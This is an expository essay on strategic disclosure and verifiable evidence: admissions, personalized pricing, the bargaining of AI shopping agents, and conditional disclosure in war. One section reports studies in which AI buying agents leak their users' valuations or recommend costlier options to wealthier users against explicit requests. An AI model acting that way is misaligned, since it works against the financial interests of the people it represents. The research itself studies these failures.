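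Their theorem does not cover the joint venture, which fails the first condition because an agent at 0.8 gains by proving its reliability if the venture would otherwise reject it along with weaker applicants. Vagueness survives in the committee's case because the committee has nothing to gain from full disclosure. It survives in the joint venture because the venture accepts the strong applicant anyway in the vague equilibrium, so the applicant has no reason to prove its reliability.

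### Choosing among the equilibria

Full disclosure remains an equilibrium in the joint venture because the venture assumes the worst about any message that nobody sends in equilibrium. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) proposes one of several tests of whether such assumptions are reasonable. It considers whether a group of types could announce that they will all depart from the equilibrium. The equilibrium fails the test if the group's members are the only types both able and willing to join, and all of them gain when the receiver correctly understands who has joined.

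In one of their examples, an incumbent politician knows whether the state of the world favours a left-wing or a right-wing challenger. The two states are equally likely, and he can prove which one holds or say nothing. The voter gets 1 from electing the challenger the state favours, 0 from electing the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. She keeps him if she learns nothing, so in one equilibrium he stays silent in both states and wins. In another, she takes silence as a sign that the left-wing challenger is better, and the incumbent loses whatever he does. That inference is hard to justify, because he could point out that he benefits from silence in both states, so she should infer nothing from it. Only the first equilibrium survives the test.

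The test can also favour partial disclosure. Suppose an applicant is either reliable or unreliable and runs on one of two cloud providers, and that revealing anything about its provider hurts the applicant. If all applicants stay silent, the reliable ones can announce that they will prove their reliability and nothing else. Unreliable applicants cannot do the same, so silence fails the test. Full disclosure also fails because it needlessly reveals the provider. In the surviving equilibrium, applicants reveal their reliability and conceal their provider.

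Gieczewski and Titova show that the equilibria that pass can be built step by step. The procedure first finds the group that can obtain the highest common payoff with evidence that nobody outside it can produce. It then sets that group aside and repeats the search among the remaining types, subject to limits that keep the result an equilibrium. The procedure can fail, and Gieczewski and Titova give an example with three types in which no equilibrium passes. With two types, some equilibrium always does.

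The test rules out neither full disclosure nor "at least 0.2" in the joint venture. Under full disclosure, agents between 0.2 and 0.6 could announce that they will prove "at least 0.2", but they would need stronger agents to join them. Agents above 0.6 are already accepted and gain nothing by switching, so the venture would conclude that the announcement came only from agents below 0.6 and reject them. In the "at least 0.2" equilibrium, only agents below 0.2 have anything to gain, and they cannot reach the threshold on their own. The procedure picks out a single equilibrium under conditions that include different groups earning different payoffs, but here every admitted group earns the same payoff. More familiar tests do not help either, since Shishkin and colleagues found that all the equilibria of this form in their model pass the standard ones.

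If the venture gave its more reliable members a slightly larger share of the profits, the agent at 0.95 would want to stand out from a group with an average of 0.6, and unraveling would resume from the top. If agents placed some value on privacy instead, those above 0.6 would prefer the vaguer proof as long as it secured them a place. In practice, how much agents disclose may depend more on such small incentives, and on what earlier applicants did, than on the main question of who gets in.

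### Steering a cautious receiver with the truth

Assuming the worst about unproved claims protects the venture from vague applicants, but a slightly different kind of caution can be exploited. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a player who does not trust predictions about what the other side will do and so judges each option by its lowest possible payoff. The other player can truthfully reveal some of its future moves and withhold the rest.

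Suppose the joint venture must offer a new member one of two contracts, and the member then chooses how to carry it out. The first contract brings the venture either 0 or 2, and the second either 1 or 3. A cautious venture compares the guaranteed amounts, 0 and 1, and offers the second contract. The member then chooses the option it likes best, which happens to give the venture 3 and the member 2.

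The member can do better by committing to act, under the first contract, in the way that brings the venture 2, and truthfully revealing this. The first contract then guarantees the venture 2 instead of 0, while the second guarantees only 1, so the venture switches to the first. The member now gets 3 instead of 2, and the venture gets 2 instead of 3, even though its guarantee has risen from 1 to 2.

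The revealing player needs few disclosures even in long interactions. If each side makes *n* choices between two options, the game has 4ⁿ possible endings, but the revealing player can bring about any ending that can be induced with at most *n* disclosures. With ten choices each, that is at most ten disclosures for more than a million possible endings.

Many endings cannot be induced, however; in one of Artemov and Prud'homme's examples, only four of 16 can. A disclosure works only if it rules out the possibility that was keeping the option's guaranteed value low. In the contract example, it would fail if the member's preferred action under the first contract were the one that brings the venture 0. The best ending to aim for may also be hard to find, because the number of candidates grows exponentially. The result concerns facts about future moves, not a fixed type such as reliability, so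 it applies most directly to agents that can prove their commitments, for example by letting the other side inspect their code.

The venture errs by letting the member choose which commitment to reveal. If it also asked what the member would do under the second contract, a truthful answer would raise that contract's guaranteed value to 3, and the venture would keep its original choice. It could also work out the answer without asking if it knew what the member wanted.

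### Who words the question

The same remedy works for admissions. Suppose the venture asks each applicant to prove "at least 0.6" and rejects anyone who offers something else. All agents at or above 0.6, and only those, can comply. The venture makes the same decisions as under full disclosure, but it learns less about the agents it admits, since it cannot tell 0.65 from 0.95. A zero-knowledge proof like the one showing that a client's order was under a cap would be enough.

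Whether the venture will insist on the narrower proof depends on what applicants expect. If they believe it will, all those above 0.6 supply that proof, so an agent that offers only "at least 0.3" must be below the bar and the venture is right to reject it. If they do not believe it, strong agents may also offer only "at least 0.3". The average in that group is 0.65, and a venture that decides case by case would lose by rejecting them. The venture could avoid this problem by publishing its admission program and attesting that the program is running. Strong applicants would then supply the narrower proof, because they lose nothing by doing so.

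Sometimes neither side chooses the wording, and a platform might instead offer a single standard credential certifying that an agent's reliability is at least some fixed level. Applicants as a group would prefer a level of 0.2, while the venture would prefer 0.6. At 0.1, the venture would reject all certified agents, including the most reliable, because their average reliability would be only 0.55. At 0.7, it would admit only 30% of applicants and lose some that it wanted.

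A venture that can't control the wording could keep its bar secret. If applicants think the bar is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, their chance of admission equals the reliability the venture expects of them. An agent with reliability 0.95 would have a 60% chance if it proved "at least 0.2" along with everyone else above that level, and a 95% chance if it proved its exact reliability. Every applicant now gains from being thought more reliable, so unraveling is complete. Bond and Zeng's adviser stayed silent because she did not know which qualities her clients wanted, but these applicants know the venture wants reliability and are unsure only how much is enough. Agents may work out the bar if they apply repeatedly or compare their results, and a venture that publishes its admission program reveals it immediately.

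## A buyer whose agent can prove what the buyer would pay

An applicant wants the other side to think highly of it, but a buyer wants the seller to think she would pay only a low price. Proving exactly what she would pay does her no good if the seller can then charge that price. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2022) works out when a buyer can gain by proving something less exact.

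Suppose a buyer's agent is trying to buy a software licence that only one company sells, and an extra copy costs the company nothing. The most the buyer would pay, her valuation, is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The agent decides what to prove about her valuation, then the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it.

### All or nothing

If buyers can't prove what they would pay, the seller has to charge everyone the same price. With values measured as fractions of $100, a price *p* attracts a share 1 − *p* of buyers and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 1/2. At that price, the seller's average profit is 1/4 and the buyers' average gain is 1/8. The half of buyers with values below 1/2 go without a licence that would have cost nothing to supply, which wastes another 1/8.

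If the delegate has simple evidence, it can either prove the buyer's exact valuation or say nothing. Proving it gains the buyer nothing, because the seller then charges her full valuation. So if silent buyers are charged a price *s*, everyone with a valuation above *s* will stay silent. This price can't be below 1/2. If it were, the seller would earn at most *s*(1 − *s*) from silent buyers. It could earn more, 1/4, by charging them 1/2, because everyone with a valuation above 1/2 is silent and would still buy. A buyer can therefore pay less than 1/2, the price the seller would choose if it charged everyone the same, only by giving up her whole gain.

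Some equilibria are worse for her. In one, the seller takes silence to mean a valuation of $100 and charges silent buyers $100. Every buyer gains nothing whether or not she discloses, so all of them may as well disclose, and the seller collects the entire surplus of 1/2. In another, nobody discloses and the price stays at $50.

Sellers of good products disclosed because they strictly gained from it, but these buyers disclose only because they lose nothing by it, so a small drawback to either choice determines the outcome. Ali and colleagues show that if disclosure has any drawback for the buyer, even a slight loss of privacy, the only equilibrium is silence. If silence is inconvenient instead, perhaps because she has to find her way through an opt-out menu, the only equilibrium is full disclosure. A seemingly trivial default setting could therefore determine whether buyers keep 1/8 or nothing.

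### Proving a range

Buyers do better if those with low valuations can prove only that their valuations are low. Suppose everyone who values a licence below $50 has a student card and nobody else does. The seller still charges $50 to buyers without a card. Card holders' valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $50, so the seller's best price for them is $25. Those with valuations between $25 and $50 now buy a licence, and nobody pays more than before.

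With rich evidence, the same step can be repeated. If the seller knows only that a valuation lies between *a* and *b*, a price *p* in that range earns an amount proportional to *p*(*b* − *p*), which peaks at *b*/2. If *a* is at least *b*/2, the seller does best to charge *a* and sell to the whole group. The largest group, starting from the top, that the seller will serve in full therefore runs from 1/2 to 1. The remaining buyers, from 0 to 1/2, present the same problem at half the size, so the next group runs from 1/4 to 1/2, the one after from 1/8 to 1/4, and so on. Ali and colleagues call this construction greedy because each step takes as many buyers as possible.

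Each buyer proves only which interval she is in and pays the bottom of it. The top group contains half of all buyers and pays 1/2, the next contains a quarter and pays 1/4, so average profit is

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

Within each group, the average gain is half the width of the interval, which is half the price because the width equals the price. Buyers therefore gain 1/6, half of the seller's 1/3. The two amounts add up to 1/2, the whole value of the licences, because every buyer gets one. Both figures match those of Ali and colleagues.

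| What buyers prove | Share who buy | Buyers' average gain | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $12.50 | $25.00 |
| Their exact valuation | 100% | $0 | $50.00 |
| That they are below $50, if they are | 75% | $15.63 | $31.25 |
| Which halving interval they are in | 100% | $16.67 | $33.33 |

Even a buyer near the bottom of a group has no reason to leave it. Suppose she values the product at $51 and the seller cannot tell her apart from someone at $99. She already pays only $50. Proving $51 exactly would raise her price to $51, and she cannot prove that she belongs to the group below. In the certificate example, buyers paid the average value of the silent group, so its best member was always underpaid. Here the seller sets the price by the group's lowest member, so nobody is overcharged by being in it.

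A buyer who would pay up to $55 might also try proving "at most $60". If the seller inferred nothing more from this, it would expect a valuation anywhere from $0 to $60 and charge $30. Every buyer with a valuation between $50 and $60 would then offer the same proof. For a buyer, the least favorable valuation the evidence allows is the highest one, so a skeptical seller assumes $60 and charges $60, which removes the incentive to offer the proof.

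When proofs are intervals, no equilibrium gives these buyers a higher average gain. Since every licence can be sold, their average gain is highest when the average price, *P*, is lowest. If the top group runs from λ to 1, it pays λ, and the rest are a copy of the original market scaled down by λ. This gives *P* = λ(1 − λ) + λ²*P*, or *P* = λ/(1 + λ). The seller will serve the whole top group only if λ is at least 1/2, so the lowest possible average price is 1/3.

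The greedy method never leaves a buyer worse off than a single price would, whatever the distribution of valuations, but it isn't always the best method. Ali and colleagues give an example in which very nearly half of buyers value a good at 1/3, a third at 2/3 and a sixth at 1. The greedy method groups the top two types together, which gives an average price of 1/2. Grouping the bottom two instead, and charging 1 to the buyers who value the good most, lowers the average to 4/9.

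Buyers can also do better than with halving intervals if a proof can cover two separate ranges. Suppose buyers above $95 join those between $26.25 and $47.50 in proving that they are in one of those two ranges. The group has too few buyers above $95 for the seller to gain by raising its price, so it charges the whole group $26.25. Buyers between $47.50 and $95 pay $47.50, and those below $26.25 use halving intervals. Buyers' average gain rises to $18.25. The general result on vague proofs by Ali, Kleiner and Zhang implies that more elaborate groupings could bring that gain arbitrarily close to $25, with the seller earning barely more than the $25 it makes without any disclosure. But it is hard to see who would issue such credentials, or why a buyer at $60 would accept paying more than one at $97.

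Interval credentials are more familiar. Ali and colleagues give the example of the card that US food-stamp recipients can show to get half-price Amazon Prime membership. Such a card can work without measuring anyone's valuation, as long as most buyers with high valuations don't have one.

Even perfect credentials do not guarantee the gain, because full disclosure is an equilibrium here too. Ali and colleagues suggest that governments, intermediaries or sellers could steer the market by choosing which proofs are available. Disclosure costs are another obstacle. The buyer with the lowest valuation in each group gains nothing from her purchase, so she will not prove her range if doing so costs even a cent. Once she drops out, the next lowest buyer is in the same position, and so on until the group is empty. An agent that produces proofs in milliseconds reduces this problem but does not remove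 it, since the buyer may still mind giving up the information. The seller earns more when buyers prove their ranges, so it may be willing to cover the cost.

### Playing two sellers against each other

When companies compete, buyers can gain from simple evidence alone. Suppose two companies sell rival versions of the software, and every buyer values both highly enough to buy one. Half the buyers prefer each version. A buyer would pay *d* more for her favourite than for the other version, and *d* is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $200. If nobody can prove anything, both companies charge $200.

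A buyer who proves *d* to both companies starts a price war over her. The company she likes less cuts its price to zero, and her favourite can then charge no more than *d*. This is excellent for a nearly indifferent buyer, who pays $40 if her *d* is $40, but much less attractive for a loyal customer whose *d* is $180.

The loyal customer can do better by telling the two companies different things. In the equilibrium that Ali and colleagues construct, a buyer with *d* above $100 proves it to the company she likes less and says nothing to her favourite. The rival again cuts its price to zero. Her favourite infers from her silence only that *d* is at least $100, and its best price is $100. The loyal customer saves $80 compared with full disclosure. Buyers with *d* below $100 still prove it to both companies, since silence would raise their price to $100.

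The average price falls from $200 to $75, at the companies' expense. No other equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is better for any buyer. Every buyer also does better than under a single price whenever preferences are symmetric between the companies and their distribution is log-concave, a standard condition that bell curves and uniform distributions meet.

Other equilibria are less favourable to buyers, but under the same conditions, competition still makes buyers better off on average in any equilibrium that meets two requirements. All buyers must buy their favourite version, and a company that receives an unexpected proof must not revise its belief about what its rival was told. Full disclosure is one such equilibrium, but it does not benefit every buyer. If most buyers are nearly indifferent between the versions, the single price is already low, and the most loyal buyers would pay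 more after revealing their preferences.

All of this assumes that each company sees only what the delegate shows it. The loyal customer would be forced back to $180 if a data broker sold the proof to both companies, or if the two sellers' agents told each other what they had seen. Disclosure costs also do less harm here than under monopoly. In one two-seller market analysed in *The Source of Data Value* (2026), buyers in the middle still disclose when costs are moderate, while those at the extremes stop.

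Car insurance offers some evidence that buyers who choose not to disclose information don't necessarily pay more. By 2017, insurers covering over 60% of US drivers offered to track their driving in return for a possible discount. Ali and colleagues cite a study by Jin and Vasserman of one such program, in which drivers who joined got substantial discounts and prices stayed the same for those who declined.

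### What a shopping agent gives away

The buyer in these models controls everything the seller learns. But a person who sends an AI agent shopping usually describes herself to it first, and the agent then behaves like someone shopping for that kind of person. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) call this role coherence and test how much it reveals.

In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, one copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 shopped for wireless headphones and another played the shop assistant, for up to four turns each. The shop had five models priced from $49.99 to $399.99. In half of the conversations, the buyer's agent received one of six short profiles with no dollar figure, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive stereo at home. The researchers had assigned each profile a target valuation between $50 and $500. In the other half, the agent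 received one of the same six amounts as a maximum budget, with strict orders to keep it secret. A third copy of the model then read each conversation, without seeing the price list or the target, and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Each profile and each budget was used in 60 conversations, for a total of 720.

The table shows the average estimates. A slope of 1 means the estimate rises by a dollar for every dollar the target rises, and a slope of 0 means the estimate does not respond to the target.

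| Target | Profile | Profile, identity cut from the transcript | Profile without money words | Secret budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $520 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

The agents with a secret budget kept it secret fairly well. Those with a profile had no number to hide, but the reader recovered the target almost dollar for dollar. Taking words like "budget" and "afford" out of the profiles weakened the effect only a little, as did deleting occupations, hobbies and possessions from the finished transcripts. The remaining clues were in how the agents shopped. The student's agent deliberated over a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's asked about driver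 impedance and did not object to a price of $399.99.

Alavi and Nozari conclude that the signal lies in how the agent shops, not in who it says the buyer is. The deletion test doesn't quite establish this, because the shop assistant had heard the full description before it was deleted and had used it to choose which headphones to recommend. Those recommendations stayed in the transcript, and the reader could have learned a lot from repeated suggestions of the cheapest headphones.

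The slope of 1.00 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the targets are what two marketing professors thought such people would pay, not data from real people. The result shows that a language model interprets the social cues much as the professors do. When Alavi and Nozari wrote two more profiles for the $300 level, the average estimates for the three versions ranged from $290 to $480. They used one model for every role and argue from theory that other models would behave similarly, but this hasn't been tested.

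Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models access to the profiles or inboxes of invented users who all made the same request. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8's recommendations to these users averaged $198 more for a flight and $284 a month more for health insurance. Some models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users even when the user had asked for the cheapest one. A seller who sees what such an agent asks for learns something about its principal's means, and the principal may overpay even before the seller adjusts any price.

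Opening offers can be just as revealing. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), researchers trained a seller's agent with buyers that all opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever their budgets, so that the agent couldn't identify the high-budget buyers in the first turn.

### What the leak is worth to a seller

Suppose a buyer would pay $200 for headphones and her delegate proves only that her valuation is between $150 and $300. If valuations are spread evenly over that range, the seller charges $150 and she gains $50. If the seller can tell from the conversation that her valuation is between $180 and $220, it charges $180 and she gains only $20. No further proof will help her, because the seller is already charging the lowest valuation it thinks possible. Ali and colleagues likewise find that when a seller holds its own data on a buyer, a proof can lower the price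 only if the seller would otherwise have set a price too high for some buyers.

Current estimates are not that precise. Only 58% of those based on profiles fell within 25% of the target, and the average estimate for the $200 profile was $260, more than that buyer would pay. A seller would have to correct for such errors, but it could learn to. Even rough targeting is already profitable. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut buyers' total gain by 23%, although more than 60% of buyers paid less.

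Once sellers set prices based on an agent's manner, buyers have a reason to change it. A wealthy buyer can tell her agent she is a graduate student, though she can't easily get a student card. An agent's manner would then become cheap talk, and sellers would have to give it less weight. But an agent that believes it is shopping for a student may choose headphones suited to a student, so buyers who care most about getting the right product would probably still leak some information about what they would pay.

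A seller's agent also might not make full use of what it learned. *Who Should Know What?* reports bargaining experiments in which two agents running the same model knew either that a mutually beneficial price existed or exactly what the good was worth to each side. The score was 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal. Giving the agents the exact figures instead of the vague information raised the average score for GPT-6 Sol from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered it for Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17. So a buyer whose limit is known may still get a fair price with some models, but with others the exact figures lead to lopsided deals or none.

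Anthropic's Project Deal shows how readily agents acting for real people give such information away. Its agents worked from interviews, which were much like the profiles in the headphone experiment, and the bicycle buyer's agent volunteered that he had up to $100. The seller's side could have guessed that figure, because the participants were all colleagues and Anthropic had given each of them a $100 budget. The disclosure also didn't reveal how much the buyer valued a bicycle.

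The project provides little evidence about the rest of the problem. No agent could prove anything, nobody measured what sellers inferred, and most of the goods were one-off second-hand items rather than copies that a company sells to many people at different prices. The choice of model had the strongest measured effect. The same buyer paid $65 for a folding bike in one run and $38 for it in another, where the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented the seller. Across all runs, sellers with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Participants rated the deals equally fair with either model, so a person whose agent gave away too much might never notice.

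### Keeping the answer from the seller

Telling an agent to be discreet works better for hiding a specific number than for hiding what its behavior reveals about its user. Benchmarks can test directly whether an agent discloses a number. In one item from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), the owner of a used Honda tells her selling agent to hide her $12,000 minimum, and a buyer then asks the agent for the lowest price it would take. If an agent instead suggests that its user is wealthy by the way it shops, there is no comparable sentence to look for.

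Alavi and Nozari therefore propose changing what the agent knows or what the seller can see. An intermediary could turn the buyer's description into a generic request, the agent could vary the persona it presents from one session to the next, or many buyers could shop through a shared service that hides who is behind each conversation. They have not tested these proposals, all of which make the agent less able to find what the buyer would like. Priyanshu and colleagues tested withholding information and found that blocking the user's financial details almost closed the gap in flight prices. But blocking employment details widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, because the model relied more on the remaining financial clues.

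The seller could also commit to ignoring the conversation when it sets the price. Xie distinguishes evidence about which kinds of data went into a price from evidence that the promised pricing rule produced it. A seller's delegate could in principle provide both, and so prove that it set the price without reading the conversation. The buyer's agent could then talk freely. But this evidence covers only the inputs the seller has declared, so it would not show whether a person had read the transcript before choosing the pricing rule.

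Kuwahara and Mikami (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare*, show that a platform's promise to reveal nothing about any individual buyer protects buyers less than it seems to. In a simplified case, two buyers each value a licence at either $60 or $100, independently and with equal probability. Without further information, the seller charges both $60. The platform, which knows both valuations, then announces only whether they are the same. By itself, the announcement gives the seller no information about either buyer's valuation. But the seller can ask each buyer's agent for that buyer's valuation and combine the answer with the announcement to work out the other buyer's. Neither agent gains by lying, since its answer affects only the other buyer's price, and both buyers end up paying their full valuations. Kuwahara and Mikami also prove that a platform under this privacy rule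 can still achieve every division of the gains that it could without the rule, including those that favour buyers.

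## A country whose inspectors would also find its weak point

A country that proves too much about itself risks being attacked, which is worse than the higher price a buyer risks. But two countries that want to avoid a war need to know something about each other's strength, because the deal each will accept depends on how well it expects to do in a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked what stops rational leaders from finding a deal both would accept.

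### Why rational countries fight

In Fearon's example, two parties must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each more than $30. More generally, if country A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*_A and *c*_B, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B. Such a range exists whenever war is costly, as long as the countries can divide what they are fighting over and do not enjoy gambling.

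Fearon found two convincing reasons why countries fail to agree on a deal in this range. A country may be unable to commit to one, for example because it is growing stronger and will demand more later. Leaders also know more than their opponents about their own strength and resolve, and have an incentive to misrepresent both.

Diplomacy does not remove the second problem, because warnings are cheap talk. Fearon proved that in a simple crisis model, an opponent that does not choose its demand at random makes the same demand whatever the other side announces, so the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from the Russians. Mobilizing troops is more convincing, because a less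 determined country would not risk it, but it can also cause the war.

Proof of strength is more convincing than words, but it may reveal how to defeat the country that offers it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russia's weaknesses and a plan to exploit them. Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the plan might have ruined it. Slantchev shows in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong country may even pretend to be weak so that it can surprise its enemy if war comes.

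It is unclear how often secrets about military strength cause wars. If they often did, we would expect leaders facing a stubborn opponent to sometimes conclude that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon knew of no crisis in which this had clearly happened.

### A strong country that stays silent

DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted a model from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* to describe a country with this kind of secret. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of it, and if country 2 refuses, they fight for all of it. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 does not.

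Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2's expected payoff from war is then 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that country 2 is strong.

An offer of 0.7 would satisfy both types and leave country 1 with 0.3. An offer of 0.3 satisfies only the weak type. Country 1 then keeps 0.7 if country 2 is weak, but has to fight if it is strong, which is worth only 0.1. On average this gives country 1

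0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52

Country 1 therefore offers 0.3 and accepts a 30% risk of war. It would make the safer offer only if it thought the chance of facing a strong country was above two thirds. War destroys 0.2 that the two sides could have shared.

Country 2 could try to prevent the war by inviting inspectors to assess its army. But it also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would see that too. Country 1 currently considers both places equally likely. Suppose that after a sneak attack on the right place, country 1 would gain 0.04 and country 2 would lose 0.05, while after an attack on the wrong place, country 1 would lose 0.06. Country 1 would lose 0.01 on average by choosing a place at random, so it does not attack now, but it would attack if an inspection revealed the weak point.

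An inspection that proved country 2 strong would raise the offer to 0.7, exactly what a strong country expects from war. Country 1 would keep the whole 0.2 that peace saves. Country 2 would also suffer the sneak attack and end up with 0.65. Even a far smaller loss from exposure would keep it silent.

Skeptical beliefs do not help here. If country 1 takes silence as a sign of weakness, it offers 0.3, and the strong country fights and still gets its 0.7. A seller whose silence lowered her price had no such alternative. Skepticism also fails for the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a result by Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet that unraveling is complete if there is no cycle of types in which each wants to be mistaken for the next. The two locations form such a cycle, since a country with its weak point in the first place wants country 1 to believe it is in the second, and vice versa.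 Country 1 therefore has no single worst case to assume when the other country stays silent.

### Proving strength alone

The weak point matters only because the inspection that proves country 2's strength would also reveal it. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, a strong country would lose nothing by doing so. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the analysis, concludes that a strong country would prefer to give this proof, so any country that refused would reveal that it was weak.

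When country 1 makes the only offer, however, the strong country gets 0.7 whether it proves its strength or fights, so it is indifferent between the two. It is like the buyer who proves exactly what she would pay and is then charged that amount. Peace is one equilibrium, but if inspections leave country 2 even slightly worse off, the result is war again.

Country 1 could break the tie by promising 0.72 to any country that proves its strength. It would then keep 0.28 instead of the 0.1 it gets from fighting. But once country 1 has seen the proof, it could offer only 0.7 and country 2 would still accept, so country 2 will believe the promise only if it is binding.

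The result changes if country 2 makes the final demand. Country 1 expects only 0.1 from fighting a strong opponent, so a country that has proved its strength can demand 0.9. If inspectors also find its weak point, it still gets 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. A strong country could also demand 0.9 without proof, but weak countries, which can otherwise get 0.5, would copy the demand unless country 1 refused it at least two thirds of the time. So without proof, the strong country would get at most about 0.77 on average. It will disclose everything as long as exposure lowers its payoff by less than about 0.13, and country 1 can then infer that a country that stays silent is weak. Disclosure therefore depends on whether the country that takes the risk also gets a large enough share of what peace saves.

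Even a country that can prove any true statement about itself sometimes cannot prove its strength without also revealing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a village whose warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, with tougher warriors higher up. An invader wants to land its paratroopers close to the warriors, and the village wants them to land far from its homes. Because tougher warriors camp higher, proving how tough they are also reveals something about where they are. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, villages disclose only if their warriors are strong enough, and the others stay silent and fight.

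An AI agent could easily be in this position. If it can prove what it can do only by sharing its source code or all of its network's parameters, the other side may also learn how to exploit it.

### Disclosure with a condition attached

Country 2 would admit the inspectors if country 1 were already bound to make a fair offer and leave the weak point alone. This is conditional disclosure, in which a player discloses information only if the other side is bound to a stated response. DiGiovanni and Clifton model it with "devices", which are binding instructions that each player submits after learning its own type. The instructions specify whether to disclose that type to each of the other players and how to act, and both can depend on which devices the others have submitted.

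In the war example, the devices could work as follows:

1. Country 1 submits a device that offers country 2 a share equal to its proven chance of winning and rules out a sneak attack. Country 2 submits a device that discloses its type and accepts this offer.
2. Each device checks whether the other is the one it was written for.
3. If both match, country 2's device discloses everything, and country 1's device gives it 0.8 if it is strong or 0.4 if it is weak.
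4. If country 1 has submitted anything else, country 2's device discloses nothing and goes to war. If country 2 has submitted anything else, country 1's device offers it nothing, which leaves it to fight.

Country 1 learns where the weak point is only after it can no longer attack it. A strong country gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and a weak one gets 0.4 by admitting its weakness instead of the 0.3 it would get by refusing.

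With more than two players, matching devices still disclose to one another so that they can coordinate the punishment, but they disclose nothing to the player who deviated, because a punishment may work only while its target is uncertain about the other players' private information. In an earlier design by Peters and Szentes, devices disclosed first and then punished anyone who had not done the same, so a player who kept its own information secret could use what it had learned against those punishing it.

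A promise to disclose if the other side discloses can be circular when the other side has made the same promise. The devices avoid this by checking what the other device is instead of predicting what it will do. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitment to Schelling in 1956. In Howard's 1971 version, only one player at a time could make its action depend on the other's. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how two computer programs could do this simultaneously in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both submit this program, neither gains by submitting a different one.

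### What the folk theorem promises

A folk theorem describes all the payoffs players could get in equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with conditional disclosure, a set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan based on everyone's true types, and possibly on a random signal that all players can observe, would produce them. Second, they must be interim individually rational, meaning that each player, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others shared their information among themselves, kept it from that player and did their best to punish it.

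In the example, if we ignore the sneak attack, the second condition means that a strong country 2 must get at least 0.7 and a weak one at least 0.3. Country 1 must get at least 0.38 on average, because that is what it would get by fighting both types (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5). Many peaceful deals meet these requirements.

| Outcome | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 | Country 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
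| No disclosure, 30% risk of war | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Peace, country 1 keeps all the savings | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Peace, split by the chance of winning | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Peace, country 2 keeps all the savings | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Unlike most theories of bargaining, the theorem does not require a deal to be incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain by pretending to be a different type. Forges proved a similar folk theorem in 2013 for players who can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their types, and there the condition is necessary. In the example, this condition rules out peace. Any peaceful deal must give a strong country at least 0.7. If country 2 only has to say that it is strong, a weak country will say so too, so both types will get at least 0.7 and country 1 will get at most 0.3. Country 1 would rather fight both types and get 0.38. If country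 2 has to prove that it is strong, this problem disappears because a weak country cannot pass for a strong one.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed how much incentive compatibility can reduce the gains from ordinary trade. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good. If the possible valuations overlap, no set of rules can guarantee that trade happens whenever it would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidizes the deal or forces them to take part. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, then under the best possible rules the two trade only when the buyer values the good at least $25 more than the seller does. They miss over 40% of the trades that would have benefited both and lose about 16% of the possible gain.

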